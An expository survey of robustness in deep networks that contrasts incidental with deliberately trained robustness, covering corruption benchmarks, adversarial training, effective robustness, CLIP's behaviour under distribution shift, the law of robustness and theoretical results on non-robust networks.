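# Incidental and deliberately trained robustness in deep networks, and how far each generalizes

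## What robustness is, and when it is incidental or trained

Robustness, in machine learning, is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs differ from its training data, by chance or by an attacker's design. For example, a camera lens may fog over, a robot may step onto ice, or someone may alter a picture to get it past a filter. Deep networks, the layered models behind most current image recognition, chatbots and learned robot control, often do badly on such inputs after doing well on ordinary tests. Some hold up much better than others. Their robustness is trained if engineers taught them to withstand the disturbance, and incidental if engineers built them for ordinary accuracy and they turned out to be hard to disturb.

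*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) compared a network with trained robustness and one with incidental robustness against a baseline. The baseline was ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million adjustable weights, trained on the 1.3 million labelled photographs in ImageNet. The network with trained robustness was also a ResNet-50, but its training images had speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor. The other was ResNet-152, a related network with 60 million weights and no noise in its training. The main test was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It consists of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions, and the version used here has 15 types, each at five strengths. Scores are errors on a scale where 100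 matches AlexNet, an early network, so lower is better.

| Network | Noise (3 tests) | Blur (4) | Weather (4) | Digital (4) | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 trained on speckle noise | 51.0 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

The two improved networks almost tie overall, but the three noise tests account for nearly three quarters of the gain from speckle training. They account for about a fifth of the larger network's gain, which matches their share of the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the networks on a different kind of disturbance, using drawings, toys and embroidery of familiar objects. The baseline got 63.9% wrong, the speckle-trained network 62.1% and the larger network 58.7%. Part of the larger network's lead comes from its higher general accuracy, since ResNet-152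 also makes fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs (21.7% against 23.9%).

Robustness from training on a disturbance can be narrower still. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fell close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. Networks trained on eight disturbances at once scored only 11 to 14% on a kind of noise left out of their training, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a newer type of image network on blurred pictures. Its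 accuracy rose from 64.9% to 75.3% on new blurred pictures but hardly changed on noisy ones. Training on speckle noise did help with three other kinds of noise, so it is not obvious how similar two disturbances must be for training to carry over.

### Shifts, attacks and threat models

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. A natural shift occurs in unmodified data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on images of storefronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada, and its error rate was 27.2% on storefronts in those countries and 56.7% on storefronts in France. A synthetic shift comes from altering existing inputs, such as by blurring a photograph.

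An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err, such as a cat photograph whose pixels have been changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the classifier labels it "dog". Whether a defence works depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they know about the model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses one in which the attacker knows the model completely and may change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

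In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network and uses its weights to compute gradients. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to raise the model's error fastest, and the attacker changes the image accordingly. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values, the gradient becomes zero and the usual method stops working, so an adaptive attacker replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. A held-out attack is a kind of attack not used in training, such as rotation against a network trained only on small pixel changes.

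The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs, or of attempts, on which the attacker gets the intended result. If 20 of 200 disguised requests draw a forbidden answer from a chatbot, the rate is 10%. A low rate can come from a robust model or from a weak attack. Croce and colleagues treat measured accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy because a stronger attack may lower it.

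### Training for the worst case and for the average case

Adversarial training means attacking the training inputs during training, so that the model learns to answer them correctly. The idea dates from 2014, according to Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*. Its standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, whose version has an inner part, the attack, and an outer part, the training:

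$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y), \qquad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[W(\theta, x, y)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of such pairs. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$ that the threat model permits. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. In the first formula, the attacker picks the permitted change that maximizes the loss, and $W$ is that maximum. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the data, and training looks for the weights that minimize the average.

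Finding the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it. They start from a random permitted change, take a small step in the direction that raises the loss, move back to the nearest permitted point if the step left $\mathcal{S}$, and repeat. They then update the weights on the altered image as in ordinary training. From 100,000 random starts on each of five images, the search kept ending at similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. A small worst-case loss across $\mathcal{S}$ guarantees a small loss for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, but not for changes outside it.

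Data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training inputs, replaces the maximum with an average. In the version that *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) describes, the change is random Gaussian noise:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

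The term $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$ means that each pixel's noise is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Training adds this noise to only half of each batch, which protects accuracy on clean images. Speckle training belongs to this family. Gao and colleagues call their blur training adversarial, but it belongs here too because no attacker chooses the blur.

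In robotics, domain randomization trains a control policy, the function that turns a robot's observations into actions, in many simulated versions of its environment. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write the goal as maximizing $\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}[J(\theta,\xi)]$. Here $\xi$ lists the properties of one simulated world, such as masses, friction, motor delays and lighting, $p(\xi)$ is the distribution from which the engineer draws them, and $J$ is the expected reward in that world for a policy with weights $\theta$. Usually the engineer draws a new world at the start of each training episode. The purpose is to make the policy work on the physical robot despite the "reality gap", the mismatch between any simulator and that robot.

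The switch from a maximum to an average matters because attackers search for rare, disastrous changes, which barely move an average. Networks can therefore withstand random noise and still fall to adversarial attacks, a point that *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) takes from earlier work. Worst-case training does not guarantee average-case robustness either, because everyday corruptions mostly lie outside $\mathcal{S}$. In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 94.0 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, against 76.7 for the untreated baseline. It also misclassified 46.2% of ordinary photographs, nearly double the baseline's rate, so some of the damage was not specific to corruptions.

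### The counterfactual test

Trained robustness comes from a part of training chosen to produce it, and is lost or reduced when that part is removed. Incidental robustness appears although no part of training was chosen to produce it. Removing the part chosen for robustness and retraining with everything else the same tests whether the robustness depends on it. For example, removing speckle noise from training returns the score from 68.3 to 76.7. The test can't be applied to ResNet-152, because no part of its training was chosen for robustness.

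Model size is one incidental source of robustness, but an unreliable one. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied everyday edits such as JPEG compression. Larger versions of Meta's DINO v2 were more robust to these edits, while larger versions of OpenAI's CLIP were generally less robust. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) ranked 1,174 pretrained image models before and after adding noise. Among vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches, patch size and image resolution affected robustness to noise much more than model size did.

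Whether robustness is incidental depends on why a training ingredient was included, as well as on its effect. SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images, trains on crops, colour distortions and blur because it needs varied views of each picture. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, found that SimCLR models were unusually good on uniform noise and low contrast. Ordinary supervised networks trained with the same alterations did equally well, so the alterations were responsible. Removing them would presumably remove the robustness to noise, but they were not added for that purpose, so the robustness is incidental by the definitions above.

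It is harder to say whether an image model trained on varied web data is robust incidentally or by design. Hendrycks and colleagues report that training on about a billion Instagram pictures cut a large network's error on drawings and other renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%. ImageNet's collectors had told annotators to leave drawings out, but Instagram is full of them, so without inspecting the pictures Hendrycks and colleagues could not say whether renditions were a shift for that model. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) similarly suggests that models combining vision and language cope with many common corruptions, presumably because web data contain so many corrupted images. Robustness to drawings is incidental if whoever collected the training data wanted more data and got drawings along with it, and trained if they added the same drawings to make the model cope with drawings, even though the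 weights could be identical in both cases. Filtering out the drawings and retraining would show how much the result depends on them, whatever the collectors intended.

A chat model's refusals are robust if they persist when a user rewords a harmful request, translates it or puts it in a story. If the developers trained the model to refuse only plainly worded requests, any refusal of a disguised request is incidental robustness of a trained behaviour. If they also trained on disguised requests, the trained share of the robustness can be measured by removing that part of the training and seeing how far refusals of disguised requests drop. Removing all refusal training would make the model stop refusing even plain requests, which would show only that refusal is a trained behaviour. Most real chat models probably have some robustness of each kind.

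For a robot trained under domain randomization, it is easy to test whether the robustness was trained by removing the randomization. The engineer fixes every simulated property at its best estimate, trains a second policy, and runs both policies on the real robot. If the second policy slips on a floor that the first one crosses, the robustness to friction was trained. This test covers only the properties that the engineer varied. If the robot also keeps its balance with a bent leg, and no simulation varied the legs, that robustness is incidental, or at most a by-product of training for something else.

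So one model can have both incidental and trained robustness, and we can measure how much of each it has. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) compares a model that answers questions about pictures with a version given an extra denoising task in training. Under heavy noise, the plain model's score on one benchmark falls by 4.5 points, from 61.9 to 57.4, while the denoising-trained version's falls by 3.1, from 63.5 to 60.4. The denoising task therefore reduced the drop by 1.4 points. The rest of the robustness that keeps the score near 60 was there without it. Training can also be more or less directed at robustness, and here the designers also wanted a better match between the model's visual and language processing.

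"Incidental" and "trained" describe where robustness came from, not how strong it is. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, a ResNet-50 trained with two elaborate forms of augmentation scored 53.6, far better than ResNet-152's 69.3. The large network trained on Instagram pictures scored 51.7 without any robustness training. The same large network scored 44.5 when trained with both augmentations but without the Instagram pictures. Researchers disagree about whether the origin of robustness predicts how far it generalizes.

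One view, associated with *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), is that scale and broad data are enough for robustness, and that special robustness training adds little on natural shifts. A rival view is that robustness must be trained for, because ordinary data seldom contain the worst-case inputs that an attacker will look for. On the coverage view, a model is robust to a new input if its training data contained something close enough to it, and fails otherwise. Whether those training examples were included deliberately or by chance is secondary.

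## The view that scale and broad data are enough

The evidence that scale and broad data are enough comes mainly from tests on photographs. Researchers have collected several new test sets for ImageNet classifiers, and on most of them the networks that do best on the original test also do best on the new one. If this pattern holds generally, an engineer who wants a robust classifier could build a more accurate one instead of training it specifically for robustness.

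*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested this on 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. The baseline was 78 networks trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet alone. The others either used a robustness method, such as adversarial training or augmentation, or were trained on far more data.

Most of the conditions were synthetic, but seven were natural shifts. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's original collection procedure with new photographs, ObjectNet shows familiar objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The other four tests use two collections of video clips, with two tests per collection. In one, the model labels a single frame per clip. In the harder one, it must also correctly label up to 20 near-identical neighbouring frames. People had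 checked the labels, so an ideal classifier should lose very little accuracy on these sets.

### Effective and relative robustness

More accurate models usually do better on shifted photographs too, so a higher score there doesn't show that a robustness method worked. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model's accuracy on shifted photographs with the value its ordinary accuracy predicts. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the ordinary test and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline networks fall close to a straight line when $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is plotted against $\mathrm{acc}_1$. The $r^2$ of the fit rounds to 1.00 for ImageNetV2, and is 0.95 for ObjectNet and 0.83 for the noisiest of the video sets.

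The line is straight only on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\ln(p/(1-p))$. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% counts for nearly 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%, because it halves the remaining errors. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$, then

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)), \qquad \tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

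Here $\rho$ is effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on unshifted data predicts. Relative robustness, $\tau$, is the change in accuracy on shifted data when a robustness method turns model $f$ into model $f'$.

Suppose a network scores 90% on the ordinary test and 76% on the shifted one, and that after a robustness method it scores 80% and 75%. The drop between the tests has shrunk from 14 points to 5. If the line predicts 79% on the shifted test for a network with 90% ordinary accuracy and 68% for one with 80%, the method has raised effective robustness, $\rho$, by ten points, from −3 to +7. But $\tau$ is −1, because the network now scores one point lower on the shifted photographs.

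Real networks can have similar $\rho$ but very different accuracy. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel had a $\rho$ of 1.35 points, and the largest of the networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.26. But the ResNet-50 classified 47.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 85.4% for the Instagram-trained network. A useful method should raise both $\rho$ and $\tau$.

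### What lifted models above the line

Most robustness methods did not help on the natural shifts, but more data sometimes did. On ImageNetV2, $\rho$ was 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000, about 1.5 for the Instagram networks, and 1.1 for EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million Google images. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had a $\rho$ of −0.23, and one network pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of 21,841 classes had −1.35. The gains were also small. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 expected from the line.

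Adding more photographs of the same kind seems to make a model more accurate without lifting it above the line. Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, and others on fewer of its classes. Accuracy changed, but $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 did not. The experiment only covered datasets smaller than ImageNet, so quantity might start to help above that size.

Adversarial training did better on video. On one of the two video sets where every neighbouring frame counts, adversarially trained models had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points. The ResNet-50s among them, which can be compared with a standard ResNet-50, averaged a $\rho$ of 4.3 and a $\tau$ of −8.5. They were steadier from frame to frame than their low accuracy predicted, but the standard ResNet-50 labelled more clips correctly.

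Even in this evidence, some trained robustness did carry over to natural shifts. On the other video collection, training on JPEG-compressed images gave a ResNet-50 a $\rho$ of 5.4 and a $\tau$ of 6.3, though it did not help consistently on the other shifts. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions that Taori and colleagues analysed separately, one adversarially trained network reached a $\rho$ of 22.7 and a $\tau$ of 5.7. The best model with extra data had a $\rho$ of 29.1, but its training images may have included renditions.

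Robustness to synthetic changes is a poor guide to robustness to natural ones. Among models with a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. For example, training on images with altered colour saturation cut a network's accuracy loss under that alteration from 12 points to 1, but its accuracy loss on video frames was 18 points, compared with 19 for the network without that training.

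Taori and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion than the view their paper now supports. They found that models trained on 1,000 times more data were still far from closing the gap, and they expected that closing it would take new algorithms.

### Why accuracy predicts so much, and when it stops

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 trained models to look for the same pattern elsewhere. They found it in a repeat collection of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes ($R^2$ of 0.997), and in satellite images from later years than the training images (0.984). Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as deep networks. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line.

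This trend partly supports the scale view, because anything that raises ordinary accuracy also raises shifted accuracy at a predictable rate. But a larger model on the same line has no more effective robustness than a small one, and models on the line are still less accurate on the shifted test than on the ordinary one. Only a different kind of training data can raise a model above the line, and it does so inconsistently. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but followed a separate line for wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

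On some shifts, there is little linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data. Models that recognized tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 pictures lowered the $R^2$ of the linear fit between the two accuracies to 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the pictures, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

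Miller and colleagues account for both the line and its failures with a toy problem. Inputs are points in $d$ dimensions, with one class centred on $\mu$, the other on $-\mu$, and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ around each centre. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $a$, adds a step of length $b$ in direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the noise by $c$. The second class's centre moves as a mirror image. For a classifier with weights $\theta$ that separates the classes with a flat boundary through the origin, the accuracies satisfy

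$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{b}{c\,\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and stretches the scale much as the logit does. The first term is the same straight line for every model. The second term depends on how closely $\Delta$ lines up with a model's weights $\theta$. In 100,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given $\theta$, so the last fraction is typically around 0.003 and the models stay on the line.

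An attacker who knows the models can choose $\Delta$ to point directly against the weights of one of them. The fraction is then −1 for that model and different for the others, so models with equal ordinary accuracy can differ greatly in accuracy under attack. Pretraining data can have the opposite effect if it contains information about $\Delta$, because a model can then learn weights that suit the shift. In this toy problem, good results on natural shifts are therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

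### CLIP and later image models

The best evidence for broad data came a year after Taori and colleagues' study, from OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP can classify photographs without training on ImageNet's labels, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and the model picks the one that best matches the photograph. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models. CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones by up to 75%.

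The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best CLIP model, the same model after adaptation to ImageNet, and EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate ImageNet model in the comparison. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the ImageNet classes.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3 | 80.2 | 84.9 | 74.7 | 47.6 |
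| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.9 | 60.2 |
| CLIP, adapted to ImageNet | 85.4 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 57.4 |

Zero-shot CLIP was 12 points behind EfficientNet-L2 on ordinary photographs and 14 points ahead on renditions. EfficientNet-L2 still scored higher on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. CLIP's largest leads were on the video sets, partly because those sets use broad classes like "person". An ImageNet model can only recognize these through narrower classes such as baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, while CLIP can use the word itself. Writing captions for each dataset's own classes added 5 points of effective robustness on average, with most of the gain on a few sets.

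This robustness can easily be lost when the model is adapted. Radford and colleagues kept the network fixed and fitted only a final linear classifier to ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 9.2 points, which they equate with about three years of progress in the field. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2 but fell on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A, and the average over all seven shifts fell slightly. Effective robustness shrank as they used more ImageNet photographs for the fitting. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that fine-tuned CLIP models keep a significant part of their robustness, though less than the zero-shot versions. Broad data may therefore be enough only if nobody later adapts the model to a narrow dataset, and such fine-tuning is very common.

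CLIP's advantage also seems specific to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally failed to beat standard models on other kinds of shift. The advantage appears to come from the training images, since *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found no gain from captions when the images stayed the same. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that the standard test sets are shifted relative to ImageNet, so they leave it unclear how well models trained on web data handle images that are unusual for them.

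Researchers still use these sets. *U-JEPA* (November 2026) tests a new image model on ImageNetV2 (10,000 pictures), ImageNet-A (7,500), ImageNet-R (30,000) and ImageNet-Sketch (50,889). Training on narrow data also still produces fragile models. In *Fast and Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on 500 photographs for each of 100 classes scored 77.1% on ordinary photographs, close to zero-shot CLIP's 76.2%. It scored 66.1% on ImageNetV2, 30.8% on ImageNet-R, 21.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 4.3% on ImageNet-A. The comparison with CLIP is rough, because CLIP had 1,000 classes to choose from and ImageNet-A is made of pictures that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. Still, CLIP's 58-point lead on ImageNet-R is hard to attribute to these differences when the two models have similar accuracy on ordinary photographs.

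A model can do well on ImageNet-A without training on web captions. *Later Is Better* (2026) lists scores of 49.7% for ViT-B and 47.3% for a caption-trained CLIP model built on ViT-B. DeiT-S, a smaller vision transformer, scores 18.7%.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

There is also a theoretical argument for size. A model is hard to disturb if its output changes slowly as its input changes. The Lipschitz constant $L$ measures this: it is the smallest number for which $|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$ holds for every pair of inputs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions closely enough to fit part of the noise must have, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

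$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting $n$ examples takes only about $n$ parameters, but with that many, $L$ is at least around $\sqrt{d}$, which is 28 for 784-pixel images. Lowering this bound to a constant takes about $nd$ parameters, or 784 times as many for these images.

The proof is a counting argument. It assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, which means that a smooth function of a random input almost always stays close to its average. A function fixed in advance with a small $L$ therefore takes at least one of the values +1 and −1 with probability below about $e^{-d/L^2}$. If the labels are random and both values occur often among them, the chance that the function matches all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. If the model can represent $N$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$. For a model with $p$ parameters,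 $\ln N$ is roughly $p$, so a fit is very unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which can be rearranged to give the law.

The result is a lower bound on $L$, so a model that fits the noise must be large to be smooth, but a large model isn't necessarily smooth. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit with $n(d+1)$ parameters, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find one. A network with a trillion parameters could therefore satisfy the law and still have an enormous $L$.

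A smooth fit to the training data doesn't determine how well a model does on new data under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, and one of its bounds shows how much the error under attack can differ between training examples and new ones. Suppose the labels have a noise variance of 0.04, a model with $L = 1$ fits them exactly, and an attacker can move each input by 0.1. The model's worst-case squared error is then at most 0.01 on the training examples but at least 0.04 on new ones.

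*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without the isoperimetry assumption, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. The law of robustness also doesn't apply to a model whose training stops before it starts to fit the noise.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law predicts that 1 to 10 million are needed if the digits vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions. That is a decent match for such a rough estimate, but the experiments used adversarial training. They support the claim that robustness training needs a large network, but they don't show that size alone is enough.

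Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They called their reasoning highly speculative. The estimate uses the full collection of 14 million images. The same calculation for the 1.3 million images in the standard task gives about a tenth as many parameters.

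### Size and attack success in 36 image models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of size more directly. They tested 36 image models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and fitted the average attack success rate, in percent, to the number of parameters $P$:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} P$$

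A model with ten times as many parameters has an attack success rate about 13 points lower, and ten times as much training data lowers the rate by 3.2 points. Since larger models usually have larger training sets, Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both at once, and the reductions were then 12.5 points for size and only 0.5 for data.

That seems to contradict Taori and colleagues, who found that data helped but model size did not. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the measure. An attack success rate leaves out images that the model already got wrong, but it doesn't subtract the robustness that ordinary accuracy predicts, so a larger model's better general performance counts as robustness. Data also matters in ways that the number of images doesn't capture. Four CLIP models with the same architecture and different training sets had attack success rates from 18.5% to 27.1%.

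Individual models' results differ widely from the formula's. It gives 42% for ResNet-50, which was nearer 50%, 30% for SwinV2-L (198 million parameters), which was at 16.8%, and 20% for the largest DINO v2 model, which had the best result of all at 10.3%. Because there are only 36 models, and they also differ in architecture and training method, the 13 points describe a trend among existing models. Enlarging one particular model may have a different effect.

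The word "attack" also needs care here. The average gives equal weight to six categories:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- overlays of circles at four levels of opacity
- overlays of polygons in various arrangements
- objects cut out and pasted onto black or noisy backgrounds
- the corruptions of ImageNet-C
- the renditions of ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R is the only natural shift among these, so the 13 points mostly concern synthetic changes chosen without regard to the model. None of the changes is a white-box attack, and none was found by searching for what would hurt a particular model most. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

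Even on these changes, a little extra training could make up for a much smaller model. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for three passes through ImageNet, with a faint polygon overlay on half the pictures. On ten easy classes under a denser and much more opaque overlay, it scored 87.2%, compared with 26.2% for a ResNet-50 without the fine-tuning and 86.5% for a DINO v2 model more than three times its size. The gain did not carry over to overlays in new colours. Scale also has a limit, since they extrapolate that a model would need at least 263 trillion training images to bring attack success down to zero.

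Taori and colleagues included gradient-based attacks among their synthetic tests. Under these attacks, the largest Instagram network, trained on a billion extra pictures, averaged 24.1% accuracy, compared with 21.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

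## The view that robustness must be trained for

The scale view has the most difficulty explaining results from white-box attacks. RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on CIFAR-10 pictures whose pixels the attacker may change by up to 8/255. After ordinary training, the convolutional network WideResNet-28-10 correctly labels 94.78% of the unaltered pictures and 0.0% of the attacked ones, compared with 10% for random guessing. After adversarial training with 20 million extra synthetic pictures, a network with the same architecture correctly labels 92.44% of the unaltered pictures and 67.31% of the attacked ones.

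Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on unaltered inputs, so it does not penalize a network for relying on features that a tiny change can flip. A pixel pattern too faint for people to see may predict the label well in both training and test photographs. A network that uses the pattern becomes more accurate, so high accuracy on an ordinary test is no evidence that the network is safe from an attacker who reverses the pattern.

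A linear classifier shows how tiny changes add up. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier gives each number a weight of +1 or −1 and decides by the sign of the sum. An attacker who knows the weights can move every number by 8/255 in whichever direction pushes the sum toward the wrong sign, which shifts it by about 96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by about 1.7. If the sums are usually around 20, random changes almost never alter the classifier's answer, but it gets every attacked picture wrong. Deep networks aren't linear, but for small changes their gradients give an attacker much the same information as the weights do here.

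### Robust networks that ordinary training misses

This would matter less if ordinary training tended to find a robust network whenever one existed. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that it can fail to. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, under gradient descent with infinitely small steps. By earlier results, once such training gets every example right, the direction of the weights $\theta$ converges to a stationary point of

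$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

where $N_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $x_i$ and $y_i$ is its label, +1 or −1. Training therefore favours small weights that still classify every example with some margin. That margin is in the network's output, and it doesn't guarantee that an attacker has to move the input far.

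Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result from training examples to new ones. Their data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres $\mu_j$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to one another, and all points in a cluster have the same label $y_j$. Two classifiers that get such data right are

$$f_{\text{avg}}(x)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\,\mu_j^{\top}x, \qquad f_{\text{unit}}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{4}{d}\,\mu_j^{\top}x-2\right)$$

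$f_{\text{avg}}$ adds all the clusters into a single direction, while $f_{\text{unit}}$ has a separate hidden unit for each cluster. With 10,000 dimensions, 100 clusters whose centres are at exact right angles, and almost no noise, an attacker must move an input by about 71 to change the answer of $f_{\text{unit}}$, which is half the distance to the nearest centre with the other label. A move of 10 is enough for $f_{\text{avg}}$, because the attacker can push along all 100 cluster directions at once, whereas only one unit of $f_{\text{unit}}$ is active near any given example.

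Frei and colleagues proved that the trained networks have the same weakness as $f_{\text{avg}}$. If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a change of size proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips the predicted label on almost any new input, although a network exists that withstands changes of up to $\sqrt d/8$. Up to sign, the same change works for almost every input and for every network that the training could converge to. The result holds at any width, so a network can have the many parameters that Bubeck and Sellke's law requires for a smooth fit and still be fragile.

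*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) showed how this happens in a similar setting. When gradient descent starts from small weights, each hidden unit's weights approach an average of cluster centres, even though a network with a separate unit for each cluster would be more robust.

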